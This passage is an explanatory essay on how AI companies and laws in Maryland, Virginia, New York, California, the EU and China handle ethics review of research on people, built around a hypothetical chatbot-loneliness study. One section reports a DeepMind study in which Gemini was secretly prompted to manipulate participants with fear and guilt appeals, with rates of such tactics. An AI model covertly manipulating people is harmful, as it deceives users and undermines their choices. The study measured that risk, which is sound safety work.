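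The program also publishes advice, such as Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025), a list of questions to help researchers think about the effects of using a particular dataset. A framework for clinical research on AI, written partly by the commercial IRB WCG, refers to the list. Because the list can't block a study, its instructions tell researchers to go to their IRB for official reviews as well.

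### Google DeepMind's two routes

Google DeepMind modeled its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) on the IRBs of hospitals and universities, according to Paterson and Hawkins (2022) in *Best practices for data enrichment*. The committee oversees experiments that study people, such as research on how they make decisions with an AI system. Jindal (2022) wrote in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* that it has an external chair and follows IRB protocols.

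DeepMind sends paid data work elsewhere. It calls this work data enrichment, which includes labeling data and evaluating models. As Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes it, every project that uses human data starts with the same application form. DeepMind then sorts projects by whether they involve research participants or data workers. Studies of participants go to the ethics committee. Projects with data workers go to representatives of five internal teams, covering responsible development, ethics research, law, security and data. (Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, and it helped DeepMind design this process.)

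The sorting resembles the from/about test that Kaushik and colleagues proposed for crowdworkers, but Jindal adds a reason that misreads the Common Rule. She writes that an IRB has jurisdiction only if participants can opt in and out freely and their payment doesn't depend on completing a task successfully. Under the Common Rule, the freedom to leave is a protection that researchers owe to subjects, not part of the definition of a subject. If it were part of the definition, a researcher could take people out of the IRB's jurisdiction by making it harder for them to quit.

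Partnership on AI acknowledges that the line between data workers and human subjects is blurry. Some DeepMind teams wanted workers' instinctive answers, which could not be wrong, so the usual advice to show workers examples of common mistakes did not apply. Those workers are close to being human subjects, because the company is collecting information about how they think. Red-teaming could also fall on either side of the line. Someone whom DeepMind pays to find faults in a model would presumably count as a data worker, but a study of what makes some people better at finding faults should go to HuBREC.

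### Rules for paid data workers

The guidance that DeepMind adopted for data workers is more specific than most research ethics, particularly about money. Partnership on AI drew it from a white paper it had published in 2021. It asks companies to:

- pay everyone above the local living wage;
- run a pilot first;
- choose workers who suit the task;
- give them tested instructions;
- set up a regular way for them to communicate with the researchers.

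DeepMind allows no exceptions to the living wage or to workers' right to contact the researchers. A team that wants any other exception has to justify it. DeepMind also banned mass rejections, in which a client refuses a large batch of finished tasks, often leaving workers unpaid and with lower ratings on the platform. It pays workers for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud, and it uses only suppliers that pay in cash, not vouchers.

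The wage rule is hard to apply on some platforms because they tell clients only which country a worker lives in, and living costs vary a lot within a country. In that case DeepMind's researchers use the national average, which will be too low for workers in expensive cities.

An ordinary IRB might have done less for these workers. IRBs look at payment mainly to see whether it could pressure people into taking part, and they rarely ask whether it is enough to live on. But none of the five guidelines covers disturbing content, the main hazard for red-teamers. Also, everyone who reviews these projects works for DeepMind.

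The case study offers little evidence that the process works. DeepMind tried it on two research teams before introducing it everywhere, and researchers said it was efficient and made them think harder about workers. But the published reactions come from the people who hire data workers, and the workers would know more about whether their conditions had improved.

### Ten thousand people and a manipulative chatbot

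HuBREC oversees studies like those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. For the nine studies, the researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through crowdworking platforms and asked each one for an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

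About a third of the participants then read cards that favored one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while for the other half they prohibited deceiving people or inventing facts. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it.

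The researchers deceived participants at several points:

| Subject | What participants believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | They could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a nonprofit | The researchers had invented the nonprofit |
| Investment | They were testing an investment platform, and could stake a bonus on how their choice had performed in past markets | The funds were fictional and nobody ran the market test |
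| Health | They were testing a health platform, and could give up part of their bonus to try a supplement | The supplements did not exist |

In the policy studies, participants couldn't leave the browser window, which stopped them from looking up the nonprofit. At the end, everyone had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz about it. This is a better debriefing than most, because a quiz catches people who would otherwise click past the text.

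Gemini was most persuasive about investments. Among people who were neutral or already leaned toward the fund it was promoting, 49 percent moved strongly toward the fund when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 42 percent when it didn't, compared with 17 percent of those who read the cards. In the policy studies, about 40 percent of people who had talked to either version agreed to sign a petition for the side it favored, compared with 34 percent of card readers. On health, Gemini often did no better than the cards. It used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its policy replies when it had instructions to do so and in 8.8 percent when it didn't, but using them more often usually made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded.

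DeepMind's study used a fake petition, whereas people in the UK AI Security Institute's study signed real ones. The fake petition kept the experiment out of politics, but the researchers had to tell more lies. This seems like the better choice, because a debriefing can correct the lies. The invented funds and supplements also protected people, since nobody could buy them afterward. The policies were real, however, and included work requirements for Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for a later survey to check that the debriefing had undone the effect on people's views.

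At least 496 people in the policy studies chose to donate part of their bonus to a nonprofit that didn't exist. An ethics committee should make sure that such participants receive their full bonus.

An American university with a federal grant would probably have needed IRB approval for these studies because they involved deception. DeepMind had no such obligation, but Akbulut and colleagues report that the work was supervised by HuBREC, which they describe as an internal board "chaired by independent academics". Earlier versions of the experiments went through the same approval process.

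The studies also tested a product. DeepMind had already published some of the results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes the model and its risks. So DeepMind's committee oversees safety tests of a commercial model, at least when they measure how the model changes people's beliefs and behavior. Other companies could also have a committee oversee their uplift trials, some of which they have reported without mentioning any ethics review.

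### What HuBREC changed

Akbulut and colleagues don't say whether the committee asked for any changes, but ethical limits seem to have affected the design. The researchers also had Gemini talk to simulated participants, partly because they could then prompt it to act "more adversarially than was acceptable in human studies". When instructed to use manipulative tactics, Gemini used them in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real people, though the researchers attribute this mainly to differences in how simulated and real participants behave. They also wrote that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and cited the Belmont Report. They don't say who set these limits, and careful researchers might have set them without a committee.

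Other papers describe the committee's review just as briefly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a DeepMind study of how people respond to a personalized AI over repeated conversations, reports that HuBREC "reviewed and approved" it. The word "approved" suggests that the committee can also refuse, but DeepMind doesn't say in its descriptions of the committee whether an executive could overrule a refusal.

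In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), who works at DeepMind, recommends that researchers name the body that reviewed a study, report the outcome and give the reference number if there is one. DeepMind's two statements both name the body, but only one gives a clear outcome and neither gives a reference number.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed information about review in scattered papers on individual studies. OpenAI has often relied on outside review for its research involving people. WCG reviewed the trial with MIT, Harvard reviewed the analysis of how people use ChatGPT, and Gryphon Scientific reviewed the biology trial. OpenAI reported no review for its own analysis of users' emotional conversations. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study had only an informal review by the research team.

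None of these papers cites a standing committee inside either company. Such a committee could still exist, but participants in those studies would have had no way to know about it.

| Company | Reviewers | What brings a study to them | Product tests and red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, as of 2016 | Five unnamed employees | A sensitive topic or group | Internal experiments covered |
| Microsoft | A registered IRB | Academic research with people or their data | Probably not covered unless part of academic research |
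| Google DeepMind | A committee with outside chairs | Research on participants' behavior | Some product tests covered, paid evaluation goes to staff |
| OpenAI | Outside boards, in several studies | Often a partner or contractor with its own process | Biology trial covered |
| Anthropic | The research team, in 2022 | Not stated | Red-teaming reviewed informally |

### Why a company might keep review in-house

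The best argument for an internal board is that it can see studies that would never reach an outside one. A commercial IRB reviews what its customers submit. At DeepMind, researchers have to fill in the form for every project with human data, including projects they think of as engineering. A reviewer inside the company can also learn about an experiment while the team is still designing it, when changes are easy to make.

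Reviewers' technical knowledge also matters, and McKee warns that institutional committees may not know what the newest models can do. A committee reviewing the manipulation studies had to judge how far Gemini would go if instructed to frighten people, and someone who had tested the model would have a better idea than a professor of medicine. Some of this knowledge is confidential before a model's release, but a company can give an outside reviewer access under a confidentiality agreement.

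Supporters also say internal boards are faster. This is plausible, but Facebook, Microsoft and DeepMind haven't published review times that would show it. The researchers who called DeepMind's process efficient were talking about data work, which HuBREC doesn't review.

### Conflicts of interest and closed records

The obvious objection is that the reviewers work for the company that wants the study done. McKee thinks reviewers should have no connection to the research and no conflicting interests, such as a financial stake in the outcome. An employee who owns company stock arguably has such a stake whenever a study bears on an important product. By McKee's standard, Facebook's committee of five employees was not independent. DeepMind's outside chairs are an improvement, though their independence also depends on who appoints them, how long they serve and whether they can be outvoted.

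In-house reviewers will often know the researchers as well. Will Hawkins co-wrote both DeepMind's 2022 account of its review processes and the manipulation study. This doesn't mean that Hawkins had any part in approving the study, but the people who design a company's ethics procedures sometimes have to follow them too.

A conflict of interest could also make a board too strict. The findings of the manipulation studies were uncomfortable for Google, and a company could use an ethics committee to delay or suppress such work while claiming to protect participants. Publishing the reasons for refusals would make this harder.

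Participants have few options if they think an internal board made a mistake. If HHS funds the study, they can complain to OHRP, which can investigate the institution. If the study is privately funded, the complaint usually goes back to the company. McKee adds that AI companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and that the legal language could discourage people from reporting harm even where the agreement allows it.

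*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that journals routinely waive the requirement for IRB approval when a study comes from industry, so companies can publish experiments that university researchers ethically can't, and nobody independent can repeat them. The waivers are a good reason for journals to ask companies who reviewed their studies, but the claim that independent researchers can't repeat the experiments is overstated. University boards have allowed several experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's minds. DeepMind recruited participants for its manipulation studies through crowdworking platforms and published its testing materials, so university researchers could try to repeat those studies with approval from their own IRB. When outsiders can't repeat a company's experiment, it is often because they don't have access to its users.

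### The missing evidence on results

*Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science* (2016) called it "an ongoing question" whether processes like Facebook's promote ethics. Ten years later, the question is still hard to answer because Facebook, Microsoft and DeepMind have described their procedures but not said how many studies their reviewers rejected or changed.

The available figures measure how often AI papers report an ethics review, but they don't separate companies from universities or show what the reviews achieved. McKee used a language model to read every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and AAAI from 2021 to 2023. Among the papers that had collected new data from people, 25.8 percent reported an independent ethics review. The share was 53.6 percent at NeurIPS and 9.9 percent at AAAI, probably in part because the NeurIPS checklist asks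 authors about review.

Stanford University has a different kind of board, the Ethics and Society Review, established in 2020 to look at the wider consequences of AI research. *ESR* (2021) surveyed people who had gone through the process about how much its feedback had influenced their projects, and interviewed 16 of them. The researchers warned that they had no record of participants' attitudes beforehand, and that the people who took part may have been unusually interested in ethics.

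A company could improve on this fairly easily because it keeps the original applications. It could compare each study plan as submitted with the version its board approved, then publish yearly totals of the changes and a few examples. If the board rarely changed anything, the researchers might already have been careful or the board might have been too lenient, and the examples would help outsiders tell which.

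### Adopting the Common Rule by choice

A company with no federal funding can adopt the Common Rule as its own policy. Microsoft and DeepMind have each adopted part of it. Microsoft has a registered IRB for academic research, and DeepMind follows IRB protocols for behavioral studies. Neither practice commits a company to applying the whole rule to all its work with people.

If DeepMind fully adopted the rule, including its definition of research, it couldn't leave an experiment out of review just because a product team ran it. The IRB would take over review of some studies involving data workers, because the rule doesn't exclude people for being paid. Executives couldn't approve a study that the board had rejected. DeepMind already goes further than the rule in one respect, by having an outside chair, which the rule doesn't require.

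The rule would also fit poorly in other ways. The board could not consider long-range effects, so a company would need another group to do so. Read literally, the rule could also require the board to review thousands of trivial product experiments. The exemptions would cover only some of these experiments, since many users never agree to take part.

Enforcement is the larger problem. A federalwide assurance wouldn't help much with privately funded studies, because a company that broke its own policy in such a study would not have broken the Common Rule. The company could also rewrite the policy before the next study. It could make the policy harder to abandon by including it in contracts with university partners and in participants' consent forms.

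## Laws that reach privately funded studies

A few state laws and foreign regulations cover research on people even when no federal money is involved, and a company can't drop them as it could its own review policy. To compare these rules, suppose a company in San Francisco recruits 1,000 adults online and randomly assigns each of them a chatbot with either a warm or a neutral personality. They use it for four weeks and answer a questionnaire about loneliness at the start and end. The company funds the study itself and wants to learn how a chatbot's personality affects loneliness in general.

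If the company drew its sample evenly from the US population, about 18 of the 1,000 would live in Maryland, 26 in Virginia, 58 in New York and 116 in California.

### Maryland: the federal rules without federal money

Of these four states, Maryland has the broadest law. According to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, "all research using a human subject" must follow the federal regulations, regardless of the limits those regulations set on their own coverage. Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-2001* shows that the state also uses the federal definitions, including any later revisions.

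In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) concluded that the state's law applies the federal rules regardless of who funds a study, keeps the federal exemptions, and requires researchers to have "a reasonable process" for deciding whether a study is exempt. The letter quotes federal advice from 1995 that investigators should not make this decision alone. The Common Rule's text doesn't forbid them to do so, so Maryland may be stricter here than the federal government, at least in the view of the office that enforces its law.

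The loneliness study would count as human subjects research under the federal definitions, and four weeks is too long for the exemption for benign behavioral interventions. The company would therefore need IRB approval, which it could get from a commercial board. Anyone could then ask to see the board's meeting minutes. The board may remove confidential information first, and a company testing an unreleased chatbot would probably want a lot removed. However, Relias Media's *Spotlight on Compliance* points out that the statute doesn't define how much information counts as confidential.

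It is less clear whether Maryland's law reaches a company in San Francisco. The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as covering research "conducted in Maryland", which plainly includes a study run from an office in Baltimore. The San Francisco company could argue that it conducts its research in California, but it interacts with 18 people in Maryland, and that interaction is what makes them human subjects. The argument that the law applies seems stronger, but courts are often reluctant to apply one state's law to a business in another. The company could avoid the question by excluding Maryland residents.

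The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an unlawful study. But according to the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the office may not duplicate federal enforcement, or sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation "is not warranted". If OHRP turned away a complaint about the loneliness study because it has no authority over private research, the company might argue that the state can't sue either. A court should reject that argument because accepting it would defeat the law's main purpose, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

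In 2014, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, asked the state's Attorney General to act against Facebook over the News Feed experiment and against the dating site OkCupid, which had told some badly matched users that they were good matches. The office isn't known to have sued either company. Maryland's law is a weak deterrent because nobody has used it against a technology company in more than twenty years. Participants in Maryland may also be able to sue for themselves. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), a case about children living in houses with lead paint, the state's highest court held that researchers can owe their subjects a legal duty of care.

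### Virginia: an old cross-reference and a witness

The Code of Virginia's *Chapter 5.1. Human Research* defines research in nearly the same words as the Common Rule and applies to any "person, firm, corporation, association". It exempts studies already subject to federal rules, so it matters mainly for private ones. A company that does such research must set up a committee to review and approve each study in advance. Nobody directly involved in a study may sit on the committee that reviews it.

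Virginia's law excludes federally exempt research, but it cites the exemptions by their pre-2018 number, section 46.101(b). Unlike Maryland's law, it has no provision for later revisions, so the newer exemption for benign behavioral interventions may not apply in Virginia. The state has its own exemption for "research involving survey or interview procedures" if the answers are anonymous or not sensitive. Including a questionnaire probably doesn't qualify the company's loneliness study for this exemption, because the same reasoning would exempt a drug trial that included one.

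Participants must give written consent in front of a witness. This would be awkward to arrange for 26 people recruited online, but the committee can alter or waive consent under conditions similar to the Common Rule's.

The chapter's enforcement looks weak. It lets "the institution or agency" ask a court for an injunction, but it defines those words to include the companies that do the research. It names no outside regulator to check on them.

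### New York and California: the body and the medical experiment

It is unclear whether New York's law covers the loneliness study. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 2441 Definitions*, human research must involve "physical or psychological intervention by the researcher upon the body of the subject". The words "upon the body" suggest that the study falls outside the law, because a chatbot doesn't touch anyone. But "psychological" would seem to add nothing if every intervention also had to be physical, and the same section counts psychological and social injury among the risks that make someone a human subject.

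The narrower reading is more likely, because the law's statement of purpose also refers to protection from "medical or psychological research upon his body" (Justia, *Policy and Purpose*, 2020). If a court took the broader reading, the company would need qualified staff as well as a compliant study plan. Only a "researcher" may conduct human research in the state, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 2443*. The definition covers licensed health professionals and people whom a review committee has found competent, so most chatbot engineers would need the committee's approval.

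California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, regulates only medical experiments. *Health and Safety Code section 24174* (Public.Law) defines these as damaging a person's tissues, or using a drug, device, radiation or similar agent on them, in medicine without benefit to their health; using an investigational drug or device; or withholding treatment for reasons other than the patient's health. A study of an ordinary chatbot doesn't meet this definition. A study of a chatbot that counts as a medical device could, but federal device law would probably require IRB review of that study anyway.

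California mostly regulates consent in the studies its law covers. UC Davis' older copy of the law, *Health and Safety Code Section 24170-24179.5*, requires researchers to give participants the name of an impartial person they can complain to, and to disclose any financial stake of $10,000 or more. Someone who willfully runs an experiment without consent owes each subject between $1,000 and $25,000. If those rules covered the loneliness study, nearly every employee with stock in the company would have a stake to disclose.

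### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If a company pays 200 people in a Paris office to attack an unreleased chatbot, data protection and employment law apply, but the Act's testing rules don't.

This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems this way. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products.

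The developer must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last six months and can be extended once by up to another six months. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the developer is liable for any damage. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm participants and the police must delete the participants' data.

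Under Article 61, developers must also tell participants how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and give them a copy of the dated consent record. Reversal suits a hiring tool, since an employer can reconsider a rejected application. It would make less sense for a chatbot that made someone lonelier over a month of use, because there is no single decision to reverse.

Unlike an IRB, the authority can inspect a test without warning, but its silence can also count as approval. Article 60 adds no ethics review of its own and leaves in place any that EU or national law requires.

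The loneliness study would fall outside Article 60 even if all 1,000 people lived in Europe, because companion chatbots aren't on the high-risk list. The list does include emotion recognition, so it would cover a voice version that inferred people's emotions from how they sounded. Article 60 also covers only tests before a system goes on the market, so it doesn't apply when a company tries two personalities on users of an existing chatbot, even though people are least likely to know about that kind of experiment. The Act's ban on seriously harmful manipulation still applies, and so does data protection law, which generally requires explicit consent if the answers reveal something about a person's mental health.

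The European Union's testing rules are weaker for now because the requirements they are meant to test don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026, but a company can put a hiring tool on sale without meeting the postponed requirements until they take effect, so it has little reason to go through Article 60 first. The amendment also extended Article 60 to some regulated products and lets member states set up testing schemes for products such as cars and aircraft, though these schemes wouldn't affect chatbots.

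### China's ethics committees

China's rules apply directly to companies, regardless of who funds the research. The Ministry of Science and Technology and other government bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* in 2023, effective December 1. The measures cover scientific work that tests, surveys or observes people or uses their personal data, as well as work that doesn't directly involve people but could create ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. The second category might include tests in which an AI agent can reach strangers online. The Common Rule mostly doesn't cover such tests.

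An organization working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must have its own ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including someone from outside the organization, and it can reject a study. An organization without a committee can commission an outside committee to do the review.

Some projects then need a second review by outside experts, whom a local or national authority arranges. Three of the categories on the list concern AI:

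- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or shape social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

If a Chinese company ran the loneliness study, it would need a committee's approval because it would be testing people. Whether it would also need the second review is debatable. A companion chatbot can strongly affect emotions, but the phrase about combining humans and machines may refer to closer connections, such as brain implants. The second category is broad enough to cover a popular chatbot, and it seems to concern political control more than the welfare of research participants. Projects can skip the second review if another approval process already checks their ethics.

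In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. The draft kept the two stages of review and proposed service centers that could review studies for organizations without an ethics committee. These centers would mainly help small companies.

### The DETOUR Act

The closest American proposal is the Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced. It would have required online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period to get each user's express consent before dividing users into groups for "covered research". Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent, and users under 17 could not have consented.

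Each company would also have had to set up an independent review board with the power to reject covered research, and register it with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), giving members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. Facebook declined to name its five reviewers, so disclosing names alone would have been a considerable change. Companies would have had to tell affected users the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days.

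Although the board was called "independent", the office of the bill's lead sponsor described it as internal (Office of Senator Warner, 2023), and the company would have chosen its members. The bill left the FTC to write rules protecting the members from the company's influence.

Covered research meant behavioral or psychological research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". The News Feed experiment fits this definition well. OpenAI's analysis of emotional conversations doesn't, because OpenAI only observed those users. An earlier version in the U.S. Senate had required a board for behavioral experiments "of any purpose", which would have covered far more of what platforms do. Under the narrower definition, companies don't have to review every interface change, but they can also argue that they designed a warm personality to please customers and that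 any effect on their emotions was incidental. That argument would be hard to believe if the study included a questionnaire about loneliness.

Congress Docket's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Laws that New York and California passed in 2025 require companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties could apply to both personalities in the loneliness study, but neither law requires anyone to review the experiment.

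### Arguments over extending review

The best argument for extending review is that a participant's risk doesn't depend on who pays for the study. If 1,000 people in a university study deserve an independent check before someone tries to change how lonely they feel, a company's customers do too. Senator John Thune, a cosponsor of the bill, emphasized openness and praised the provisions that would require companies to tell users when they are subjects of research meant to increase engagement, according to Augusta Free Press' *Warner, Fischer tout support for protecting consumers against dark patterns online*. Disclosure would burden companies less than prior approval, but it would often come after the experiment.

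One objection is that mandatory review restricts free speech. The government can attach conditions to its grants, but making a private company get permission before it asks people questions looks more like licensing. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger has made this argument against IRBs in general. The argument is stronger for chatbots, because both the treatment and the result are words. Under the DETOUR Act, a company would in effect have needed a board's permission to speak more warmly to half its users. The Supreme Court also recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing which posts to show can be protected expression.

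The objection is stronger against prior approval than against consent. A company required to tell people they are in an experiment can still say anything to those who agree. A law that required only consent would be easier to defend in court, but no board would judge the risks that participants can't assess for themselves.

The more practical worry is delay. The DETOUR Act had no exception for urgent safety work, so a company that discovered its chatbot was encouraging some users to harm themselves would have needed consent and a board's approval before it could compare two fixes. The bill also treated experiments more strictly than launches. A company could have changed its chatbot's personality for all 100 million users without consent or review, as long as it wasn't doing research, while a careful trial on 1,000 of them would have required both. A better bill would let a board approve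 common types of safety test in advance, and would require some review before a company makes a major change to its chatbot's emotional behavior for all users.

### The loneliness study under each law

The company's duties depend heavily on whether the 1,000 people are volunteers or existing users who don't know about the study. The table covers a chatbot that isn't a medical device and a company that follows the law of each place where participants live.

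| Law | Volunteers who agreed | Users who don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | IRB approval | IRB approval and a waiver of consent |
| Virginia | Committee approval and witnessed consent, unless waived | Committee approval and a waiver of consent |
| New York | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| California's law on medical experiments | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Outside, because the chatbot isn't high-risk | Outside for the same reason |
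| China's 2023 measures, for a Chinese company | Ethics committee approval, possibly a second review | The same, with consent a likely obstacle |
| DETOUR Act, if it had passed | Board approval, if the company is large enough and the volunteers count as users | Illegal without express consent |

For the volunteers, the company could meet most of the American requirements by getting consent and hiring a commercial IRB, though Virginia would still expect it to have its own committee. For the users who don't know about the experiment, it would need a board willing to treat a month with either personality as minimal risk. Alternatively, the company could exclude everyone in Maryland and Virginia and run the same experiment on the other 956 people without seeking approval from any of these boards.
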